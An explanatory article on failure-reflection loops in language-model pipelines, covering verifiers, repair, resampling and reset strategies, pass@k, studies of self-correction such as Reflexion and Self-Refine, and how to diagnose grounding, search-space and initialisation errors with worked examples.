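# Failure-reflection loops in language-model pipelines: checking outputs, diagnosing failures, and retrying

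## The parts of a failure-reflection loop

In a failure-reflection loop, a language model produces an output and a check accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system looks for the cause and tries again, until an output passes or it runs out of attempts. A common example is a coding assistant that runs a test suite, reads the errors and edits its own code. Researchers have used the same loop for logic puzzles, factory schedules and simulated household chores. They disagree about how much of the benefit comes from diagnosing the failure and how much from simply retrying. The choice of checker matters at least as much, because the loop returns any output that passes as a finished answer.

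A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of stages, some run by a language model, that turns a task into an output. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that generates fictional office email archives for testing question-answering systems. Starting from a short narrative, it creates a company and its staff, divides the work into large projects and the projects into tasks, expands each task into a day-by-day diary, and writes the emails from the diaries. Each stage builds on the text of the stage before, so an early mistake spreads to later stages. A typical mistake is the "future leak", in which a project description mentions something that has not happened yet. Even the best models kept making such errors however carefully the team reworded the instructions, so every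 stage ends in checks.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Retrying would be pointless if a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. It usually doesn't. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

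and the software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. More than a third of runs therefore start with something other than the likeliest move. At temperature 0.5 the likeliest move has 87%, and at temperature 2 it has 45%. Each token joins the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a single different draw can send the rest of the run elsewhere.

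The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and the outputs should in theory be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation came from the servers, which process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

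The variation also affects whether an attempt succeeds. In *A Two-Stage Reflection and Reprompting Framework*, Hu and Mercangöz (2026) had GPT-4o plan sequences of operations for a model of a factory cell. They ran it at temperature zero, five times on each of six problems. The first attempt succeeded in three of the five runs on one problem and in only one of the five on another.

### The cycle

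Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

```
attempt = 1
output  = generate(task)
repeat:
    verdict = verify(output)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return output
    if attempt = budget:
        stop with failure
    cause = diagnose(output, verdict)
    choose one, given the cause:
        repair:      output = generate(task, failed output, cause)
        resampling:  output = generate(task)
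        reset:       go back to an earlier stage,
                     drop everything that came after it,
                     output = generate(from that stage)
    attempt = attempt + 1
```

The verifier accepts or rejects the output. It can be a proof checker, a solver, a test suite, a body of data or another model. Verification is external when the verdict does not depend on the judgement of the model that produced the output. Hu and Mercangöz use a simulator that replays the proposed sequence of operations and stops at the first one that the state of the factory does not allow.

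Diagnosis identifies the cause of the failure or the stage where it arose. It can be as brief as an error message. In the factory system, the model writes a structured report that identifies the first bad step and proposes a repair, and a separate prompt then asks for the new sequence. In some designs, the diagnosis determines how the system retries. The *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), built for agents that pursue long chains of subgoals, has four possible diagnoses. The agent tries the same step again after a temporary execution failure, adds a missing prerequisite as a new subgoal, and returns to the parent goal if the task breakdown is unsuitable or it reaches a dead end.

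The budget limits attempts, tokens or time, and designs differ in what they return when it runs out. The loop that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses returns nothing if the verifier has rejected every candidate. *REPOT* (2026), a method for planning problems, returns the part of the plan that is valid so far. Returning unfinished work is reasonable as long as the recipient can tell that it never passed the check.

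### Three ways to retry

| Operation | What the next attempt starts from | What the pipeline discards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The task, the failed output and usually the diagnosis | Nothing |
| Resampling | The same input as before | The failed output and the diagnosis |
| Reset | The state at an earlier point | Everything produced after that point |

Repair keeps the good parts of the failed output along with the bad. Resampling relies on the variation described above and needs no diagnosis. Researchers disagree about which method gets more correct answers from the same budget, and the question has its own literature.

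A reset goes further back in the run. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), the system rebuilds an agent's conversation exactly as it stood at an earlier step, then calls the model afresh for every step from there on. Resetting with no hint about what had gone wrong rescued 16% of the failing runs. The experimenters attribute these rescues to chance success on a retry and credit a repair method only with what it recovers beyond that 16%.

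Real systems combine the operations. *REPOT* resets a plan to its last valid state and keeps the diagnosis by giving the model the error message. *FCoReBench* (2024), which tests models on combinatorial puzzles, repairs a program within a run, restarts whole runs from scratch, and at the end keeps the program that did best on a set of solved examples.

### One task through the loop

In an invented word problem, a theatre sells 120 tickets for a total of 1,380 pounds. Adult tickets cost 14 pounds and child tickets cost 8. How many adults came? The pipeline has two stages. A language model first reads the problem and fills in a small table of quantities. It then writes a program that takes the numbers from the table and passes equations to a solver. The verifier is a short script that a person wrote from the original problem. It multiplies the ticket counts by the prices and compares the total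 with 1,380. The budget is four attempts.

The first program uses a variable that it never declares, so the solver stops with an error. The error message includes the variable's name, which makes diagnosis trivial. The pipeline selects repair and sends the program and the message back to the model, which adds the missing declaration.

The second program runs and returns 50 adults. The script computes 50 × 14 + 70 × 8 = 1,260, which is 120 pounds short, and rejects the answer. This time the program is correct, but the table from stage one has the two prices swapped, so any program that reads from it will use the wrong prices. The pipeline therefore discards both the table and the program and restarts from stage one. The new table is correct, and the third program returns 70 adults. The total is now 980 + 400 = 1,380, so the loop ends with one attempt unused.

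If the script had taken its prices from the pipeline's own table, the check would have passed the wrong answer on the second attempt, because fifty adults at 8 pounds and seventy children at 14 also make 1,380.

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a right output that the verifier rejects, as when a script that checks for "70" rejects "70.0". A false negative uses up an attempt, and the right answer may be lost if no attempts remain. A false positive ends the loop with a wrong output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* combines both ways of failing in one bound, which says that the chance that a step fails is at most $\rho^R + \alpha$. Here $R$ is the cap on attempts, $\rho$ is the chance that the verifier rejects any one of them, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the loop returns a wrong result as accepted. If the verifier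 rejects half of all attempts, a cap of four brings the first term down to about 6%. Raising the cap further shrinks that term towards zero but does not reduce $\alpha$.

Published systems work much like the theatre example. *NeuroProlog* (2026) turns maths problems into programs in the logic language Prolog and sorts each run into an error, a wrong answer or a right answer. It allows up to three rounds of repair, with a different repair prompt for each class of error. Telling a wrong answer from a right one requires something to compare it with, which running the program does not provide. *Logic-LM* (2023) feeds the solver's error message back to the model and stops revising when there are no more error messages. On the theatre problem, that rule would have accepted the wrong answer of 50. Some programs also ran but failed verification in *DecompGym* (2026), where models write algorithms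 that split large optimisation problems into smaller ones. Of 972 first attempts, 962 ran and 876 passed verification, a difference of 86.

### The chance that a right answer exists

Suppose each fresh attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one right answer among them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

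With $p = 0.2$, this is 0.67 for five attempts, 0.89 for ten, and 0.99 for twenty. The formula applies to resampling but not to repair, where each attempt depends on the one before.

It also holds for one task at a time, so using an average $p$ across tasks can mislead. If half the tasks in a test have $p = 0.4$ and the model can never solve the other half, the average is still 0.2, but the model solves only 46% of the tasks within five attempts.

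Researchers report this quantity as pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. They draw $m$ samples per problem (200 in their case), count the $c$ that pass the problem's unit tests, and compute

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $m$ without replacement are all wrong. Putting the observed success rate $c/m$ straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ looks simpler, but on average it comes out too low.

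A high pass@k means that a set of k samples usually contains a right answer. The pipeline still has to pick out that answer, and pass@k assumes that it always does. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on HumanEval, their set of 164 Python problems. One of their models, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program with the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from sampling was lost. For this reason, *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) scores the answer that the system selects separately from whether a right candidate was available, which can only be determined with a hidden answer key.

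The formula also helps interpret experiments that lack a resampling baseline. Hu and Mercangöz's loop succeeded in all 30 of its GPT-4o runs, 13 of them after at least one retry. On the hardest problem, all five first attempts failed, and the loop then needed 2.4 retries on average. Plain resampling with $p = 0.3$ would fail on all five first attempts about 17% of the time, would need 2.3 retries on average, and would succeed within the ten-attempt budget 97% of the time. The diagnosis may well have helped, but these results are not enough to show it.

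### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two papers from March 2023 gave the design its familiar shape. They differ in what goes back to the model after a failure.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model acts, an evaluator scores the result, and another model call uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short note on what went wrong. The note is added to a memory that holds one to three such notes, which the acting model reads before its next try. On programming tasks, the model wrote its own unit tests, at most six per problem, and revised its code until it passed them. With GPT-4, this method solved 91% of HumanEval problems, compared with 80% for a single attempt.

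On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method did slightly worse than a single attempt, 77.1% against 80.1%. Much of the gap is due to the tests the model wrote for itself. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The tests also rejected correct programs, which made up 40% of the rejections on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues preferred rejecting correct programs to accepting wrong ones, because a model that reconsiders a rejected program may notice that the test is wrong and keep the code.

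Their other baselines did retry. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the comparison system also started over, but without writing a reflection. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the reflecting system finished 130 of 134 tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, retrying without reflection fixed none of the questions that the first attempt had missed, which would put $p$ near zero for each. The system compared each answer with the correct one between trials, so the reflecting model always had a reliable signal that it had failed.

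In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a single model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it, without any outside signal. The model could see all earlier drafts and feedback, and it revised for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores were on average about 20 percentage points higher than for a single draft from the same model, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies, which is based on preference judgements, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. On the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues also tested whether extra drafts alone could explain the gains, by comparing the refined output with four drafts that ChatGPT produced without feedback. People preferred the refined version to all four, but this test measured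 preference and doesn't show how the two methods would compare on tasks with right or wrong answers.

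## Self-review compared with outside checks

The script in the theatre problem was a useful check because its prices did not come from the pipeline's own table. More generally, a check is external to the extent that its errors are independent of the generator's.

Suppose a model answers 10% of tasks wrongly and a checker misses one wrong answer in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the errors the model tends to make, it accepts wrong answers on 1% of tasks. If it shares the misunderstanding behind every one of those errors, it catches none of them and accepts wrong answers on 10% of tasks. A checker must also be accurate, because even a coin toss errs independently of the model.

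The common kinds of check run roughly from most to least independent:

| Check | What it establishes | How it can go wrong along with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the rules of a formal logic | The model wrote the statement to be proved |
| Solver | The stated constraints do or don't have a solution | The model wrote the constraints |
| Program execution | What the code does on the inputs tried | The model chose the inputs or the expected results |
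| Comparison with data | The output agrees with records or measurements | The model chose the data, or learned from data with the same mistake |
| Second model | Another model finds no fault | Both models learned from similar text |
| Same model | The model finds no fault in its own work | Whatever caused the error is still there |

The order is only rough, because an expert-written test suite is a better check than a solver working on constraints that misrepresent the task.

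When a model writes tests for its own code, running them is an outside check because the interpreter executes the program as it stands, but the expected results still come from the model. If a specification asks for the numbers from 1 to 10 and the model takes that to exclude 10, its program will stop at 9, its test will check for nine numbers, and the program will pass. A misspelt variable will still cause a failure. Self-written tests, like those in *Reflexion*, can therefore catch slips in the code but not misreadings of the task.

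A second model's errors are also not fully independent of the first's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and errors were more correlated among the more accurate models. Song's own experiment used 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the generating model, each in a fresh session, together caught 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Moving the review to a fresh session made no significant difference. The planted errors may not be ones the generating model tends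 to make, so the experiment may understate the harm from shared blind spots. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who argue for self-review assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that a model able to attempt an answer can also check one, and that the model will act on the errors it finds.

For many problems, it is proven, or nearly so, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match can take a long search, while checking a colouring takes one pass over the links. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that this applies to algorithms, and that a language model that mostly retrieves text resembling its training data has no reason to find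 checking easier. The retrieval description looks dated now that models settle open problems in mathematics, but the narrower objection still holds, because a task that is easy for a ten-line program can be hard for a model.

Recent evidence on proofs favours the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two frontier models at judging competition-level proofs that people had already graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, though up to 25% less consistent from one run to the next. With a set of specialised prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed on a par with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so checking proofs well evidently doesn't require the strongest model. However, the study compared the models only as checkers, so it doesn't show how much harder it is for the same models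 to write proofs.

Whether the premise holds also depends on the task. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Sudoku with long multiplication. A wrong Sudoku entry can visibly break a rule, for example by repeating a number within its row, but a wrong intermediate line in a multiplication looks like any other line and can only be checked by redoing the steps that led to it.

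### Can a model find its own errors?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct label, as in earlier work. In the other, the model had no labels and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

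| Model and test | One attempt | Review, stopping on correct labels | Two rounds of review, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the loop uses labels to check answers, it never reopens a right one, so accuracy can only rise. This explains the gains that *Reflexion* and similar systems had reported on question answering. Gains are even easier on multiple-choice questions because, as Stechly and colleagues note, a system that is told each time its answer is wrong can find the right option by elimination. Without labels, the models changed right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about one point on GSM8K and 34 points on CommonSenseQA, where Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review itself pushed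 the model towards another plausible option.

They found a different fault in one of the *Self-Refine* experiments, in which a model had to write text using a given list of concepts. The feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the original prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction reduced the score to 75.1%.

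Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on network colouring, planning problems, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, allowing up to 15 rounds. When GPT-4 judged its own solutions, performance fell in almost every domain, largely because it rejected and replaced valid solutions. When a sound verifier judged them instead, performance rose substantially. More detailed feedback from the verifier often made little difference. Resending the original prompt until the verifier accepted a solution kept most or all of the gain, which suggests that the critique added very little beyond the verdict.

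Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed almost perfectly with one another. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step (or correctly reported no mistake) 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2, the only model reviewing its own work, was right at most 25% of the time. Asking about each step separately turned up more mistakes but also more false alarms, as one would expect if each extra question gives the model another chance to report an error.

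These are old models. *ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026; not Jie Huang, who led the 2023 paper) tested somewhat newer ones, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Every three steps, the model was prompted to go through a checklist covering its progress, consistency, assumptions, direction and whether to continue. The checklist did not beat a plain single answer on any scored task. An audit of 100 checklists from Qwen classed 90 as boilerplate, along the lines of "no contradictions, on track, continue", and only 8 as substantive. In 60 runs with each model, the checklist changed one answer, from one wrong answer to another.

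*ReFlect* also reports that, across 300 problems, nine kinds of check accepted wrong answers at rates of 76% to 98%. The rates barely differed whether the check involved asking the model, running code or asking a second model. One of the nine had access to the correct answer, and its rate was 87%. Huang does not explain this figure, although a check that compares each answer with the correct one should almost never accept a wrong one.

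The scoring is a likely explanation. An accepted output counts as wrong if it scores below 1.0, and these methods seldom or never got full marks on three of the six task families, which make up half of the problems. Answers about scientific papers earn credit for the words they share with a reference answer, and household plans for the proportion of correct actions. Software patches scored zero throughout because the models wrote prose where the scorer required a patch file. An answer could therefore be right in substance and still count as a wrong acceptance. The check with the correct answers also included a format check, and may have relied on format alone where an exact comparison was impossible. Its accuracy was no better than that of the other variants, whereas using correct labels to decide when to stop had raised accuracy in every test Huang and colleagues ran.

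Average scores for these variants were only about 20%, which also affects how to read the reported rate. The definition leaves open whether that rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If it is, a check that accepted everything would have a rate near 80%. The figures are consistent with useless checks, but they do not measure how often a wrong answer passes a check. The gain from outside computation also depends on scoring. Sending maths and finance problems to Python raised the average from 15% to 28% in the first comparison. After Huang rescored the finance problems and averaged three runs, the corresponding averages were 26.9% and 29.3%.

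Results on stronger models are more mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were good at recognising their own correct solutions to hard maths problems. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct solutions and as few as 85% of another model's. Both models were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be hard to spot, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

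Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) introduced flaws into reasoning about images and gave that reasoning to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both the models and people found missing premises harder to detect than contradictions or fabrications. None of these studies covers the models released in the second half of 2026.

### Does a model act on what it finds?

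Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake, resampled that step until it came out differently, and let the model finish the solution. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the step was chosen at random. Knowing the location clearly helped. "Correct" in the paper's title has a modest meaning, though, because the model only generated the step again, without being told what was wrong with it or writing a repair.

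Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models can use a critique. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each new question also had to have a single right answer and could not copy a published one. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The system then told the generating model which questions had failed and asked it to explain why and write advice for itself. The model tried again with that advice in its prompt. The comparison was a plain retry without advice.

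The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after the retry. Items that had already passed stayed in the total, so the rate could not fall. The models recovered about 27% of the failed items, not far above the 23% that passed the first time, so simply trying again would explain most of the overall gain. Models that had to write questions from scratch recovered about 13% of failures, compared with a first-time pass rate of 17%. Models that adapted existing trick questions recovered 44%, compared with 29%, which looks like more than chance. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of advice.

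When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match in 75% of cases. The excess of about 11 points is real but small compared with the 85% match rate. The judges also agreed only moderately with human coders. Still, the models did not have to find the failure themselves in this test, and they often repeated it anyway.

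Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often re-examine an answer without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark each candidate answer, and counted all text after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

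A model should confirm its first answer when that answer is right, so the 90% figure alone is weak evidence of whether these models can check themselves. The method also misses any error that a model catches before its first answer. Still, the small gain is a change from 2023, when review without labels lowered accuracy. Some of the benefit of reflection seems to come from training on it. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer or after the sixth, with the same number of tokens in each set. Training on the longer solutions led to accuracy about 4 points higher, nearly all of it because first answers were better.

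### When self-checking is bound to help

Yu and colleagues proved that even a weak self-check can improve results. In their simplified task, a model has to get $n$ steps right in a row, and one wrong step spoils the answer. It proposes a right step with probability $\mu$ and then labels the step right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", it discards the step and draws another. Let $e_-$ be the chance that it rejects a right step and $e_+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

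$$p = \frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+},$$

and the chance of a right final answer is $p^n$, compared with $\mu^n$ without checking. A little algebra shows that $p$ is greater than $\mu$ exactly when

$$e_- + e_+ < 1.$$

For self-review to help, the model must be more likely to accept a right step than a wrong one. With $\mu = 0.8$ and ten steps, the unchecked model succeeds 11% of the time. A checker that rejects 20% of right steps and accepts 50% of wrong ones raises this to 23%. If it rejects 60% of right steps instead, the two error rates sum to 1.1 and success falls to 7%.

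The result assumes an unlimited budget and error rates that stay the same on every draw. With a limited budget, false negatives are especially harmful. If a run of rejections is a sign that the model is stuck, the limit on $e_-$ becomes stricter. The assumption of constant rates excludes the case where one misunderstanding leads the model to repeat the same wrong step and approve it each time.

The proof doesn't contradict the experiments from 2023 and 2024, because it concerns resampling, where the model discards a rejected step and draws a new one with the same chance of success. Huang and colleagues and Stechly and colleagues instead showed the model its earlier answer along with a critique, and an answer to that prompt may be worse than a fresh one. A checker that would help as a filter can therefore do harm when its rejections lead the model to revise its answer.

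Yu and colleagues tested self-checking on tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters, which learned multiplication and Sudoku. It raised accuracy for all but the smallest. The models checked their own work when they ran, but they had learned to do so from an external source, labels supplied by a rule-based program. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicitly training small language models in verification also made them much more accurate at judging their own solutions and those of other models.

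Training on final answers alone may not have that effect. When Yu and colleagues rewarded their multiplication models only for correct results, the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Accuracy on familiar kinds of problem rose because rejecting less helped when attempts were limited.

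## Grounding, search-space and initialisation errors

Even an accurate check shows only that an output is wrong, and the best way to retry depends on why it is wrong. In the theatre problem, rewriting the program could not help while the two prices were swapped in the table. Once the code runs, many of the remaining failures have one of three causes, and each requires a different change.

In a grounding error, the pipeline's symbols, data or formal statement do not match what the task describes, as with the swapped prices. In a search-space error, none of the candidates the pipeline can produce is right. A theatre pipeline that could only return multiples of 20 would never find 70 adults, however often it tried. In an initialisation error, the pipeline can produce a right answer, but the search starts from a point that does not lead to it. The starting point may be a first guess at a number,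 or a first draft, plan or prompt that steers everything a language model writes afterwards.

In all three definitions, "right" means right for the task itself. An answer can be perfect for the pipeline's version of the task and still be wrong, which makes grounding errors hard to notice.

When someone knows the right answer, as on a benchmark, they can separate the causes in three steps. First, they give the known answer to the pipeline's check. If the check rejects it, the pipeline has a grounding error or a faulty check. If the check accepts it, they find out whether the pipeline could have produced that answer. If it could not, the pipeline has a search-space error. If it could, they start the search close to the answer. If the search now succeeds after failing from its usual start, the pipeline had an initialisation error. In ordinary use nobody knows the answer, so people have to rely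 on weaker tests.

| Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding error | The output may score well but conflicts with facts from outside the pipeline | Compare the data, symbols or formal statement with the original task, without relying on the pipeline's own reading | Correct the correspondence and redo the work that depends on it |
| Search-space error | Different starts all end in failure, often with similar scores | See whether the candidate set can express a right answer, or whether adding a new kind of candidate helps where new starts do not | Widen or change the candidate set |
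| Initialisation error | Progress stalls, and different starts end in different places | Keep the data and the candidates the same and change only the start | Restart elsewhere |

The grounding test should come first because the other two tests rely on the score, which is uninformative if it was computed from the wrong data.

### Recovering a sine wave

Suppose a pipeline must recover the formula y = sin(5x) from noise-free points spread evenly between 0 and 2π. The check computes the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the data) and accepts any curve with an error below 0.01. For comparison, a flat line at zero has an error of 0.5.

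In the first version, the data file has a second column that contains sin(3x), and the pipeline reads it by mistake. It fits a curve of the form sin(ωx), finds ω = 3, and gets an error of zero. The check reads the same column, so it accepts the fit. Against the right column, the error would be 1.0, twice that of the flat line. More restarts would find ω = 3 again and make the wrong answer look better supported. Only information other than the column's values, such as its label or a fresh measurement, would expose the mistake.

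In the second version, the pipeline reads the right column but may use only cubic polynomials. The best cubic has an error of 0.46. Least-squares fitting of a cubic has a single best solution, so every restart would end there. Allowing sine functions fixes the problem. A polynomial of high enough degree would also pass the check on this interval, but it would diverge outside it.

In the third version, the data and the formula are both right, and the pipeline looks for ω by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges ω in whichever direction lowers the error. With dense, evenly spread points, the error is

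$$E(\omega) = 1-\frac{\sin(4\pi\omega)}{8\pi\omega}+\frac{5\sin(2\pi\omega)}{\pi(25-\omega^2)}.$$

The last term is a wave that grows taller as ω approaches 5, so the error has a row of shallow dips and one deep valley at 5. A search that starts at ω = 2.6, where the error is 0.93, moves to about 2.7, where the error is 0.91, and stops because the error rises on both sides. A search that starts at 4.8 reaches 5, where the error is zero.

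The deep valley runs from about 4.29 to 5.72. If the pipeline draws its starting values at random between 0 and 10, about one start in seven lands there. Ten starts then succeed 79% of the time and twenty starts 95%, so more restarts can fix this fault, unlike the other two.

The size of the error does not distinguish the faults. It is 0 for the wrong column, 0.46 for the cubic and 0.91 for the stalled sine, although only the stalled sine needs just a better start. The start at 2.6 would have reached zero error on the wrong column, because it lies in the valley around 3. Keeping the best of several failed starts can also mislead. A start at 0.2 slides almost to zero, where the curve is nearly flat and the error is about 0.50. That error is lower than the one at 2.7, but the curve is no closer to the right formula.

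Some published tools automate parts of these tests. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), a method for finding formulas in data, gives its language model a tool that looks for missing terms. The tool measures how strongly the residuals, the gaps that remain after fitting, correlate with transformed versions of the inputs. On the sine task, the residuals of the best cubic have a correlation of 0.96 with sin(5x), which strongly suggests adding a sine. But the residuals of the stalled sine also correlate with sin(5x), at about 0.68. The tool can detect that the fitted formula lacks a term, but not whether the candidate set lacks it too.

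*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) checks grounding with a round trip. The pipeline turns the task into a formal statement, translates that back into ordinary language, formalises the result again, and tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent. A mismatch suggests that at least one translation went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that they were all correct. If the theatre pipeline's first table has the prices swapped, an accurate translation back and forth will preserve the swap, and the two tables will agree. To catch that error, someone has to compare the back-translation with the original problem.

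### How published studies sort failures

No published pipeline appears to use exactly these three categories. They are one useful way among several to classify errors.

The closest match for the sine example comes from *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether systems can recover the equations of 183 three-dimensional surfaces from sampled points. Systems built on language models recovered only 4% of the equations exactly, and traditional methods 6%. To find out why, the team examined the results of two systems, LLM-SR and OpenEvolve, on ten equations with trigonometric or exponential terms. In both systems, a language model proposes formulas and a numerical optimiser fits the constants. The team calls an error a "search failure" if the formula has terms from the wrong family, such as polynomials in place of sines, and an "equation-fitting failure" if the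 families are right but their arrangement or the constants are wrong. They attribute most of the errors to equation fitting.

These two categories resemble search-space and initialisation errors but aren't the same. Both systems write formulas as programs, so in principle they could have used a sine. A formula from the wrong family may therefore result from a bad initialisation. A fitting failure may come from a bad initialisation or a weak optimiser. There is no category for grounding errors, presumably because the benchmark supplies the right data.

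The systems succeeded mainly when they found the right family early, and they seldom recovered after about 200 iterations. *PACEvolve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for equations of oscillating systems, where most searches got trapped in local minima and a search that lacked a good fit early was very unlikely to find one later. Sensitivity to the starting point could explain this pattern, but so could hard equations, which would produce it from any start. Rerunning the same equation from several starts would distinguish the two explanations.

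*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang et al., 2026) studies a different kind of task, translating logic puzzles into programs for a solver. It distinguishes programs that don't run from programs that run but misstate the problem. Misstating the problem is a grounding error, whereas a program that doesn't run has an ordinary coding fault, which falls outside the three causes.

Their hardest test consists of 230 questions from the American law school admission test. In one experiment GPT-4o wrote a single program per question, and a repair step sent back the error message whenever the program failed to run. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

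| Repair rounds allowed | Did not run | Ran, wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 119 | 83 |
| 1 | 8 | 130 | 92 |
| 2 | 6 | 119 | 105 |
| 3 | 5 | 141 | 84 |

Repair got most of the broken programs running, but in every row at least half of all questions ended with a program that ran and gave a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues infer from the last row that extra repair can improve execution without improving correctness. The drop in correct answers in that row is weak evidence for this. A third round only affects programs that still fail after two, and there were six of those, so it can hardly explain the loss of 21 correct answers. Most of the drop must be variation between runs. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the program misstated the question, since the team found eight wrong labels in the test set and one question that did not match its puzzle. A program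 that does misstate a multiple-choice question can still select the right option by chance.

The team's remedy uses the fact that each question has exactly one right option. If the solver finds that no option fits, or that several do, the program has misstated the problem, and the pipeline discards it. With GPT-4, twenty attempts per question and a majority vote, this filter raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. The filter cannot catch a misstatement if exactly one option still fits.

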